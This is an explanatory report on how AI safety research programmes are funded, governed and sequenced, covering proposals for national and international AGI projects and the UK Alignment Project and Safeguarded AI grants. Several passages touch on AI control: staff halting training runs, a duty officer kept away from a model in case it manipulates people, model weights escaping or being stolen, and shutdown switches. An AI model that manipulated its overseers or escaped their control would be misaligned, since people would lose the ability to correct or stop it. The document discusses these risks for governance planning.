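# How large coordinated AI safety research programmes are organised, funded and sequenced

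## What is a coordinated AI safety research programme, and why build one?

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, also includes making sure that the systems do no damage along the way and that people can still supervise and control them. In a coordinated programme, several organisations share money, computing power, staff or results under a common plan. Some programmes are grant funds with several backers, while others bring formerly separate teams into one organisation.

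Alignment is difficult because developers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers (the model's weights) until the model's outputs score well on a mathematical objective. That objective captures only part of what the developers want, and nobody can yet explain reliably why a trained model produces a particular output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls alignment an open scientific problem. Approaches to it include interpretability research, which examines the inner workings of models; scalable oversight, which uses some AI systems to supervise others; and control research, which develops ways to limit the damage a misaligned model could do.

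Companies, government institutes, universities and non-profits all do AI safety research. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have their own safety teams. Government institutes test those models and fund outside researchers. University groups supply much of the theory, and non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research specialise in evaluating or controlling models. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical safety and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Its technical list has 68 active organisations, most of them small, with 620 staff in total, or about nine each. The staff numbers are estimates from the organisations' websites, and readers objected that the list misses academics who do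 safety research without calling it that, so the field is probably larger.

Coordination gives AI safety research groups benefits they would not have alone. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several for companies: joint tests catch dangers that one company's testers overlook, reports of near-misses save others from repeating them, and pooled computing power lets smaller laboratories run expensive tests.

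### Why markets supply too little safety research

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others (non-rivalry) and nobody can shut others out (non-excludability). *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate as an example. Ocean fish stocks don't qualify because they run out, and satellite networks don't because their owners can exclude people. Much safety knowledge is a public good. If a team publishes a way to detect deception inside a model, every developer can use it without leaving less for the others. But producing that knowledge takes researchers, money and chips, which are private goods because they are scarce and can be withheld. The team therefore bears the cost while most of the benefit goes to others.

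Suppose a project costs *c* and brings each of *n* developers a benefit *v*. The project is worth doing if *nv* exceeds *c*, but a developer acting alone will pay for it only if *v* exceeds *c*. With ten developers and a benefit of $3 million each, any project costing between $3 million and $30 million would leave the group better off, but no developer has reason to fund it alone, and each does best to wait for another to pay. Safer models also benefit people outside the industry, and this gain doesn't appear in a company's accounts, so the real shortfall is larger.

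How bad this is depends on how separate efforts combine. AI Impacts' *Friendly AI as a global public good* treats knowledge as a "single best effort" good, meaning that one success anywhere can supply everybody. Eradicating a disease depends instead on the weakest participant, and nuclear non-proliferation depends on every country's restraint. Under this classification, safety research looks fairly tractable, because one rich government might find it worthwhile to fund all of it. Getting people to use the results is harder. If a method prevents a catastrophe only when every frontier developer adopts it, the level of protection depends on the least careful developer, regardless of the research budget.

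Blomquist and colleagues point out another difficulty, which they call safety-capability entanglement. Some safety measures also make models more capable, and some work only with very capable models. A government that sees a military or commercial advantage in such a method has a motive to keep it secret, and if it does, the knowledge is no longer a public good in practice.

Competition is the usual explanation for why the companies do not fill the gap themselves. A company that delays a release for further tests may lose customers to one that does not. A frontier model is also expensive to develop and cheap to serve to one more customer, and its value can rise with the number of users. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites theory and studies of other industries suggesting that firms competing fiercely under these conditions underinvest in safety, but it notes that direct studies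 of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

Tsoy (2026) has since analysed the question with a formal model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* and reached a less simple answer. In the model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The provider chooses how much safety training to do and bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms then add their own safety training and compete for customers. Each firm's cost per unit is *a* + *b*/*N*^*β*, where *a* is the cost after perfect training, *b* scales the extra cost of imperfect training, *N* is the effective amount of safety data, and *β* is how quickly more data reduces the extra cost.

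Accidents cost the firms money, so a firm that has fewer of them can take sales from its rivals. Competition therefore generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little, because its fees return only part of what its safety training is worth to others. Tsoy's model covers errors such as toxicity or unqualified legal advice but not catastrophic risks, so it is not conclusive for alignment research. But it does suggest that underinvestment in safety is caused less by competition itself than by benefits the investor cannot collect.

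Kraprayoon (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists. Companies will fix a chatbot that gives bad customer service because it costs them money. They have weaker reasons to pay for basic research into the unexpected abilities of larger models, years of work on defences against theft by foreign states, or the study of failures among many interacting AI agents, where it is unclear who would be liable.

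The companies' actions fit this account, though this is thin evidence. OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes as the company's only team dedicated to the safety and control of future superhuman systems. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered an index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which found that the largest AI companies had weakened key commitments. The top grade was Anthropic's C+. However, pledges are a poor measure of research spending, because a company could weaken its pledges while spending more on safety research.

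Money alone would not close the gap, because some experiments need models or computing power that only frontier developers have. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year. Developers also have internal models more capable than any they offer to the public. A university group can prove theorems or study the internals of a small open model, but it cannot retrain a frontier model with one change to see whether deceptive behaviour goes away. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* similarly says that frontier developers are well suited to work that depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing power, but have no comparative advantage in many other useful kinds of inquiry.

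### One plan or many teams?

The public-good argument justifies funding more research than the market will, but a government could do that without central direction, by funding a hundred unconnected teams. The case for a common plan is that unconnected teams may duplicate one another's work or all neglect the same problem. For instance, researchers could perfect a method of controlling dangerous models while nobody works out how to get every developer to use it.

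Resolution, a new non-profit whose founders come from the UK institute and the research group Timaeus, also argues for size because partial results in one area can complete partial results in another. For example, learning theory, the study of how training shapes a network, might show when to intervene in training, and scalable oversight might show what behaviour to aim for. The founders think superintelligence could arrive within a few years. If separate organisations exchange ideas every six months, they will have time for very few exchanges before then. A single organisation can also spread the cost of security over many projects, and it gives funders one large recipient for their money.

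However, nobody knows which approach will work. If ten approaches each have a 10% chance of success, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If all ten rest on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance is only 10%. A central planner who favours a single school of thought may therefore fund ten projects that are no more likely to produce a success than one. OpenAI gives a version of this argument for its contribution to the Alignment Project, the UK institute's grant fund of more than £27 million. It says that independent teams test diverse assumptions, and that some of their work would still matter if today's dominant methods fail to scale.

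Resolution's founders share the worry. They believe that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and they plan a federated structure in which each research director has substantial autonomy over direction, culture and hiring but still reports to one chief scientist. They also concede that experienced researchers are scarce and that their own recruiting may make the shortage worse for others. Both camps therefore want a range of approaches, but they disagree about whether one organisation can sustain it. Whether a single organisation is the better choice depends on how far colleagues come to think alike, which neither organisation has tried to measure, and on how much time is left. If time is short, the faster exchange of ideas within one organisation matters more. Over decades, separate teams could learn from one another anyway, so working independently would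 have little disadvantage.

A common plan can also make it less clear who is responsible. Blomquist and colleagues warn that talk of a shared global task must not reduce the accountability of the few developers and states that have the most power over how AI turns out.

### Protective technology first

Funders can try to change the order in which technologies arrive, as well as how much research is done. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this strategy differential technological development in 2002. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of anything with large commercial potential, but saw more hope of influencing the rate and order of development. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022)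 gives the example of low-emission energy, whose timing relative to other technologies affects how much damage climate change does.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, applies the idea to AI. Attackers and engineers can both use AI that finds software flaws, either to exploit the flaws or to repair them, so it matters a great deal which use people develop first. The institute also criticises the original concept for considering only the risks of new technology and not the harm caused by delay, such as deaths that could be prevented by medicines AI helps to find. It estimates that technical research on misuse and misalignment made up around 2% of AI papers and received roughly $100 million a year, less than the single grant described in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

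For alignment, the strategy works only if funders can tell protective research from dangerous research in advance, which is hard because the two are entangled. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, which gives its developer a reason to build a larger one. Funding for safety research could therefore speed up the arrival of the systems it was meant to prepare for.

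### Two meanings of "security" and of "capability-building"

People who argue about the order of work often ask whether security must come before capability-building. Both terms have more than one meaning, so "security first" can raise at least four different questions. "Security" can mean model security, which protects a model's weights and its developer's training secrets against theft or escape, or public security, which in aid programmes protects people and projects from violence or invasion. The UK AI Security Institute's name is closer to the second sense, since its *Our Research Agenda* covers cyberattacks, crime and other threats to the public that AI could worsen. "Capability-building" can mean capability scaling, which makes AI models more powerful, or the growth of field capacity, meaning the researchers, managers, tools and institutions available for safety work.

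| | Before capability scaling? | Before growth in field capacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Model security | Must a developer be able to stop thieves from copying its weights before it trains a stronger model? | Must outside researchers secure their own systems before they get access to frontier models? |
| Public security | Must society have defences against AI-assisted attacks before stronger models appear? | Must a country be safe from violence before donors build up its institutions? |

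Someone can answer yes to one of these questions without answering yes to the others, and either model security or field capacity could come first. Resolution expects that companies may refuse to share their best models with groups that have not invested heavily in security, which puts security first. Kraprayoon considers protecting model weights an unsolved research problem and expects defences against foreign states to take years to develop. On that view, somebody has to find and pay the researchers before good security can exist.

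### Control, money and order

Anyone who sets up a coordinated programme has to decide who controls it, who pays for it and what comes first. Kraprayoon, for example, proposes that two US government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, lead a consortium to which companies contribute model access and computing credits. A funder does not have to control the programme. OpenAI says that its $7.5 million for the Alignment Project gives it no influence over which projects are selected. Mistakes about order are the hardest to correct later, because a developer cannot recall model weights that someone has already copied, whereas a funder can still increase a budget or replace a director.

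## What forms could a single large programme take?

Some writers want programmes far larger than today's grant funds and research institutes. They would put most of the computing power, staff and secrets of frontier AI into one organisation, but they disagree about whether it should belong to a single government, a group of allies or most of the world.

Such an organisation could confine itself to research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) distinguishes an AI Safety Project, which would bring researchers, engineers and compute together to study safety, from a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would build advanced models and distribute them. In *Prioritizing International AI Research*, Frazier argues for a research body and concludes that an international one would suit the work better than a national or local one. Most of the detailed designs, however, have the programme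 train frontier models too, because some safety experiments need those models and the designers want to influence how fast the models improve. The end point of these designs is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can.

### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

The economist Samuel Hammond set out a national version in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). The US Department of Energy or another civilian agency would run a joint venture with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leaders would have to take part. The government would own new "air-gapped" data centres, which have no connection to outside networks.

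Hammond sorts research into three tiers, like the safety levels of biological laboratories. Companies could freely do low-risk work, which covers almost all commercial products. Companies working on models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, would disclose their plans in confidence, accept outside audits and keep the weights closed. The riskiest training runs could take place only in government data centres. University researchers would get facilities for studying the insides of large models, and federal agencies would get a cloud platform for training their own models.

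Hammond wants the government to train models larger than any company would find profitable, and to deliberately train some of them to misbehave, so that researchers see dangerous abilities years before they reach the market. The aim is not to slow AI down. He accepts that such a training run might produce a system nobody can control, but he would rather find out under controlled conditions. His argument depends on containing the model. An air gap stops it from copying itself over the internet, but an employee could still carry the weights out of the building.

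Hammond's budget estimate starts from the wartime project, which cost about $24 billion in today's money. The highest estimate for training GPT-4 was $200 million, so $24 billion would have paid for 120 such runs. It was a sixth of what the country lost to unemployment-insurance fraud during the Covid pandemic. Hammond thought that several billion dollars would be enough to go well beyond the commercial frontier. These figures are now out of date. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that a cluster of chips usually costs about ten times as much as one training run on it, and that on past trends a leading cluster will cost hundreds of billions of dollars by around 2030. A government that wants to own the machines has to buy the whole cluster, and $24 billion would by then cover only a fraction of a leading one.

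The name has also changed its meaning. Hammond's version was meant to stop a race among American companies, but in 2024 a US congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this call as a sign of how far the idea of a race with China has taken hold.

### A centralised US project with brakes

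One possible form is a project in which the US government controls all AGI development. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make such a project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the government should take control. One legal route is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct the supply of scarce materials and require companies to accept government contracts. The government might use it to claim so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model, although lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this.

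The design centres on a civilian board of technical experts with binding powers from Congress. The technical teams would have to present a safety case to the board before each large training run, after the run's main phase, before any internal use of the model and before the model gets new permissions. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. The board could stop a model but would have no say in how the country used it against rivals.

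Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting a duty officer, who would not interact with the model during the shift in case it had learned to manipulate people. That staff member would then have to justify the halt, perhaps within an hour, to separate audit and risk-monitoring teams, and a longer pause would need approval from higher up. Toyota gives its assembly-line workers a similar power to stop production. The president could also order a halt.

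Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. A project that followed these rules would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time, but a government that had centralised AI to win a race would have strong reasons to change the rules instead.

### A partnership with allies

Belfield's design adds other countries and keeps the companies in business. The US, allied democracies and firms such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI would jointly buy the chips, build a cluster in the United States and train frontier models on it. The closest precedent is the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which partner countries fall into three tiers. A country's tier reflects what it pays and determines how much technology it receives, whether its firms can bid for contracts and how soon it gets the aircraft.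 (The programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns.)

Besides money, allies would bring the US advanced chips from Taiwan, the Dutch machines that print them, AI researchers from Britain and Canada, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Even so, Belfield expects the US to make the decisions, because formal voting could end in deadlock or leave it outvoted. Allies could object or leave, options that the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. An ally's threat to leave is strongest before it has handed over its money and equipment, so the terms it gets at the start matter a great deal.

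Work would begin with a pilot. The partners would promise to buy the next generation of chips before it existed, build one cluster and train one model. If the pilot went well, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster. Later, chipmakers might sell their newest products first, or only, to the partnership, and companies would then have to join it or build smaller models. Users in member countries could access the models remotely, or licensed national bodies could hold copies of the weights and serve users themselves.

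Belfield ranks the allied project against a private and a purely national one on seven properties. It comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, low risk of misuse and avoiding races, second for security and last for feasibility. The ranks are one researcher's judgement and are unweighted, so the allied project's last place for feasibility could outweigh all its other ranks.

### A CERN for AI

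CERN is the Geneva laboratory where governments share particle accelerators that few could afford alone. According to the GCSP, a security-policy centre in the same city, Gary Marcus was the first to publicly propose an AI equivalent, in 2017. People now use "CERN for AI" to mean quite different things. The International Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes a European institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI, with its own research teams and with programme directors who fund outside groups. The Center budgets €30–35 billion for it over three years. Belfield's estimates suggest this could buy a cluster for the leading training runs of about 2028, but not those of about 2030. Irgens and Hoos, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, want a research centre mainly so that Europe stops depending on AI developed elsewhere, and they accuse the Commission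 of attaching the CERN name to lesser schemes.

Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a programme that would include the whole industry and, eventually, most countries. A small but growing coalition would build highly secure chips and data centres, pool its safety research and agree on a plan for scaling, train AI that is well beyond human ability, and finally distribute the benefits. These steps would overlap. At first the companies might share only electricity and guards and keep separate chips. Outside scientists could study the best models through special interfaces or on site, and the project would publish some results early to keep political support. But members would keep many training methods secret, even from one another, so that one leaker could not reveal everything.

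Brundage now thinks the biggest obstacle to building the project is the lack of a detailed plan showing how it would be feasible and fit the incentives of companies and countries. At his lecture he blamed vested interests, but he later decided that this explanation was wrong. Elliot Jones notes in a Chatham House essay on the idea that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research and OpenAI have joined calls for a coordinated international effort on safety, though joining a call commits a company to very little.

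Brundage suggests that companies might join to escape harsher regulation or nationalisation, and that countries might join to gain access to advanced AI and a voice in how others use it. He proposes starting with small matched steps, in which one company gives 1% of its compute, a second does the same, the first raises its share to 3%, and so on. He combines this with assurance contracts, which bind signatories only once enough parties have signed.

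The earlier example of ten developers shows why such a contract can work. Each gains $3 million from a project that costs, say, $20 million, so none will pay for it alone. If each promises $2 million on condition that all ten sign, each stands to gain $1 million, and a single refusal would stop the project, so every developer does best to sign. A contract that needs only eight signatures, at $2.5 million each, can still go ahead if one or two developers refuse, but then every developer would rather be one of the two that benefit without paying. Brundage leaves open the commercial terms, which a company's board would ask about first.

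### An Intelsat for AGI

The most specific proposal so far is the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), which includes a draft treaty. His model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Foreign governments would have real influence over a few major decisions, and the US would make the rest.

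The founders would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that agreed not to train their own frontier models would receive 10% for free, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other governments and to companies. Governments would vote in proportion to their shares, but companies would have no votes. The organisation would hire one or more existing developers, pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt, and own the results.

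Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could take them alone with its 52% share. Major ones, such as what values to train into the models or when to release their weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. If every share counts towards the total, the US would need almost 15 percentage points more from others. But if companies bought the whole 23% and those shares were not counted, the US would hold 52 of 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, which is enough to make major decisions alone. MacAskill's summary also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, which would prevent the US from doing so. The draft treaty omits this condition, so the allies could lose their veto.

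For countries, the plan answers Brundage's complaint. Allies get profits and a limited veto, outsiders get shares and access to AI, and the US gets help with costs and first claim on chips. Its appeal to companies is less clear. They could win contracts or buy shares, but developers that didn't win the contract would lose much of their freedom to train frontier models.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a narrower monopoly that the industry might accept more readily. It would cover only large training runs aimed at especially dangerous abilities, above all automating AI research, and companies could go on selling everything else. Governments would also subsidise AI for tasks such as forecasting and negotiating agreements. Deciding which training runs to restrict would be difficult. Rendall and colleagues point out that coding agents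 are already crucial to AI engineering, so a ban on automating AI research could reach products that companies sell today. Outsiders might also retrain a permitted model to do what the rules forbid.

### The designs compared

| | Manhattan Project for AI safety | Centralised US project | Allied partnership | CERN for AI (Brundage's version) | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the compute? | US government, for the riskiest work | US government or contractors under its control | The partnership; the cluster is in the US | Undecided; perhaps separate company chips at first | The organisation; half is in the US |
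| Who may use the models? | Companies under supervision, academics, federal agencies | Project staff, for uses the board approves | Users in member countries; the US has most access | People worldwide, with fewer limits on weaker models | Members, and outsiders in good standing |
| Who decides priorities? | Federal officials with company leaders; safety groups advise | Project leaders; the board can block unsafe steps | US government, after consulting partners | Governments and the public; perhaps some people chosen by lot | Shareholder governments; the US has a majority |
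| How do members pay? | Federal money; companies lend expertise | Federal money; no budget given | Public borrowing, private investment, chips, energy | Matched contributions of compute and staff | By buying shares or supplying goods and services |
| What is published? | Not settled; company plans stay confidential | Possibly audit reports with secrets removed | Perhaps edited safety results for rival states | Some safety and scientific results; many methods stay secret | Not settled; releasing weights needs a two-thirds vote |
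| How does a member leave? | Companies cannot | There are no outside members | It withdraws | Not settled | The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause |

The designers have thought far more about how countries would join than about how they would leave. A country that leaves can withdraw its staff and stop its payments, but each side keeps what it learned from the other. A treaty would need terms covering that knowledge.

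### Would pooling end the race?

Companies that merge their projects no longer have to beat one another. Brundage argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that fast competition is already driving developers to cut corners. A merged project with a large lead could pause for some months to fix a problem and still be first.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson doubt that the gain would be so large. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they point out that regulation could also restrain competing companies, and that teams inside one project may race each other too. Competition is also useful because rivals check each other's systems and publish safety work to look responsible.

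The effect on outsiders is harder to predict. Suppose the US is twelve months ahead of China and pooling American companies' compute would add six months to that lead. The merged project could then pause for up to a year and a half. But if China responded by merging its own projects and gained eight months, the American lead would shrink to ten months, less than before the merger. It would also be hard to pause a project that politicians had presented to voters as the way to beat China, however long its lead.

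Nobody has data on how China would respond to an American crash programme. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, a programme intended to win that race might instead start it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rates a US national project as high risk for war, permanent authoritarian rule and loss of control of AI, but low risk for misuse by terrorists and others. It rates the present light regulation as equally likely to lead to loss of control, with a higher risk of misuse and lower risks of war and authoritarian rule. These ratings are also judgements rather than data, and the institute prefers an international halt to either option.

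Shared ownership could make outsiders less afraid. Belfield argues that Washington could not easily prepare a surprise attack if it first needed several governments and companies to agree, and that the partners could show rivals edited risk assessments. MacAskill proposes giving outsiders a share of the profits and a promise to respect their sovereignty. Whether a rival believed such promises would depend on what it could check. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a separate team to develop ways of verifying limits on AI. This team could work with foreign scientists because it would handle no sensitive models.

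### One site to guard

When several companies have similar models, a thief has several chances to steal the weights of one. If each of five companies has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. A single project with the same defences would face a 10% risk. It would also have more money for protection and closer help from the intelligence agencies.

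But the risk would rise above 10%, because the project would hold the most valuable secrets in the world, and foreign spies would try harder and start sooner. Hadshar and Davidson add that a very large project has more employees and buildings to protect, and that the government could impose strict security on several companies without merging them. In the example, merging still helps unless the extra attacks more than quadruple the risk. Forethought's view is similar but more cautious. It holds that one project would probably keep models away from ordinary thieves, but that its effect on China, the best-equipped and most motivated attacker, is unclear.

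Belfield reported that in 2024 no AI company could reliably stop criminal gangs or its own employees from stealing model weights, let alone a foreign state. Defending against states could mean windowless rooms, a ban on personal phones, and vetting of employees' finances and private lives. Many researchers would dislike this, so Belfield expects companies to adopt such measures only if the government requires every company to do so. Involving allies adds further risks. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging spy in the original Manhattan Project, was a British citizen, though several of the other spies were Americans.

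MacAskill also wants to protect the weights from the project's own members. He suggests encrypting them and dividing the key among the founders so that two-thirds must agree before anyone can use it. One way to do this with nine founders and a threshold of six is Shamir's secret sharing, in which a computer picks a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, then gives each founder one other point on the curve. Any six points are enough to work out the curve and recover the key, but five give no information about it.

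This protects weights in storage, but a model has to be decrypted to run. Chips can do some computing in protected areas that even their operator cannot read, but those areas were too small for a frontier model when Brundage wrote. Until better hardware exists, whoever runs the data centre could probably copy the weights while the model is running.

### Who could stop the project?

A single project can change course as a whole. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it could set one limit for dangerous abilities and stop when it reached that limit, without losing the market to a less careful competitor. Anthropic's policy at the time, by contrast, allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if such a competitor overtook it.

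The same authority could be abused. Hadshar and Davidson argue that replacing the competing companies would remove outside experts who could expose wrongdoing, a commercial reason to sell the best models to the public, and some of the distance between AI developers and the government. A small group inside the project could more easily make the models secretly loyal to itself, or even attempt a coup. A merger also narrows the range of technical approaches, and Belfield worries that all models might come to share one training method with unforeseen flaws. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each line of safety research its own team, but the teams would still answer to the same leaders.

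Brundage replies that whoever holds the capabilities need not also hold the power. Governments require electricity monopolies to serve everyone, for instance, and higher-stakes decisions in the AI project could require more people to agree. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring such rules once it had become powerful enough. This objection applies to a congressional board, because the board depends on officials continuing to obey Congress.

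MacAskill suggests physical controls as a possible answer. He would put half of the project's compute outside the US and give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the data centres. If each leader could act alone, a small founder such as New Zealand could halt the world's leading AI project. In a note to *An international project to develop AGI*, the version in Forethought's newsletter, he admits that the US might refuse, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. This would give the smaller founders less power, because the US could continue with its remaining chips.

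Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they call this very uncertain. MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project to both private development and an American monopoly. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, and now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up AI research only moderately and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to solve alignment. If both turn out to be true, a monopoly would prevent much less danger, but someone could still abuse it.

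## How do government grant programmes for AI safety research work?

Governments already run coordinated programmes, though on a far smaller scale than the proposed single projects. Two well-documented British programmes choose their research in opposite ways. In the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute asks researchers worldwide for ideas and funds the ones its reviewers rate highest. In Safeguarded AI, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder modelled on DARPA, has one director write a technical plan and pays teams to build its parts.

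### The Alignment Project's open call

The institute opened the fund on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. The fund's first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and ARIA. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several private funders joined later, which brought the total to £27 million by February 2026.

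The UK's AI alignment project offers researchers three kinds of support. Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million. AWS provides compute as cloud credits, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported at the launch that Anthropic would provide compute too. Private investors may put venture capital into companies that want to sell alignment tools.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* explains how to apply for its alignment research grants. Universities, non-profits and companies may apply, though companies must accept extra terms. The institute welcomes people who have never worked on alignment. Applicants first submit an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they will deliver and when, and 200 on the budget. Reviewers judge whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, new and usable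 in practice, and whether the team can deliver it.

The institute then assigns each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor", who spends four weeks helping them improve their proposal. A panel that excludes the sponsors assesses the revised proposals. This is sensible, because sponsors would probably favour proposals they had helped to write.

Successful teams receive their money monthly in arrears, provided they have reported on their milestones. The institute can therefore stop paying a project that has stalled. But a team that spends £40,000 a month needs £40,000 of its own to cover the first month, and perhaps twice that if its report takes a few weeks to approve. A university can easily provide this, but a new non-profit may not be able to. In exceptional cases, the institute will consider making one payment in advance.

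The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners came from eight countries, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000.

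About one in 13 applicants succeeded, compared with six in ten of those shortlisted, so reviewers rejected most applicants based on their short expressions of interest. The published timetable gave reviewers one week to read these, or more than 100 a day. At that speed, they could easily miss good but unfamiliar ideas, which an open call is supposed to find.

The winning projects are varied. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as few goals as possible. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI, including the question of what a system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein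 and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. With today's methods, developers can't predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on, and the team wants to find out whether more predictable training can also steer models towards safer solutions.

### The second round that did not open

The UK AI Security Institute promised a second round for the summer of 2026, and its *Our priority research areas* repeated the date. But by August, its *The Alignment Project* said that the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The institute gave no reason. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an additional £120 million in October, so a general shortage of money is not an obvious explanation, but the Treasury did not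 say whether any of the money was for outside researchers.

A gap of a year or more between funding rounds affects the field's capacity, because a mathematician who moves into alignment on a first grant needs some prospect of another, and a university will hesitate to hire for a subject whose main public fund may not reopen. The UK AI Security Institute has also run smaller schemes. Its *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on questions such as misuse and cyber-attacks, and an earlier scheme that chose 20 projects on making society more resilient to AI failures.

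### Is the money independent of the companies?

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the fund, enough for roughly 12 projects of average size. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps to administer the grant. OpenAI says that it had no influence over the selection and that its money went to additional proposals that reviewers had already vetted. The dates fit this account, since full applications were due in October 2025 and the institute did not announce OpenAI as a partner until February 2026.

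OpenAI probably had little chance to shape the first round, because it joined late and held back by choice. The fund's rules would offer less protection in a later round. The guidance allows each funder in the coalition to review and score applications by its own criteria, and these reviews feed into the final decisions. Anthropic and AWS were backers from the start. A company that used this right could favour research that suits its own methods without intending to.

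Zico Kolter, one of the fund's expert advisers, sat on OpenAI's board when the fund opened. Another adviser, Bengio, has ties to LawZero, which won a grant. The advisers guide the fund's general direction, while expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the proposals, so these links don't show that any decision was biased. However, the Alignment Project's guidance has no equivalent to ARIA's rule that reviewers must withdraw from any decision in which they have a real or apparent conflict of interest.

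Funders' conflicts of interest matter little for a project in pure mathematics. They are more dangerous when a team studies the flaws of a funder's own models, especially if the team relies on that company for computing credits or hopes for another grant. The institute could easily reduce the risk by no longer letting funders score proposals and by publishing its advisers' interests.

### One director, one plan

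Safeguarded AI has a budget of £59 million, more than twice that of the Alignment Project. Safeguarded AI's first director, David Dalrymple, thought existing safety tests could never give enough assurance. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) explained the problem with the usual procedure, in which evaluators ask a model a finite set of questions and count the unsafe answers.

Suppose a model answers 3,000 questions without one unsafe answer. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the evaluators can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But this holds only for questions like the ones they asked, not for users who write different kinds of prompts or connect the model to other software.

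Dalrymple wanted a guarantee of another form: for every starting condition *C* in an infinite family *I*, the probability that the AI causes a defined harm is at most *p*. No amount of sampling can establish that, so it requires a proof. His plan was to use frontier models to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI act only within proven limits. It would work as follows for an AI that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid:

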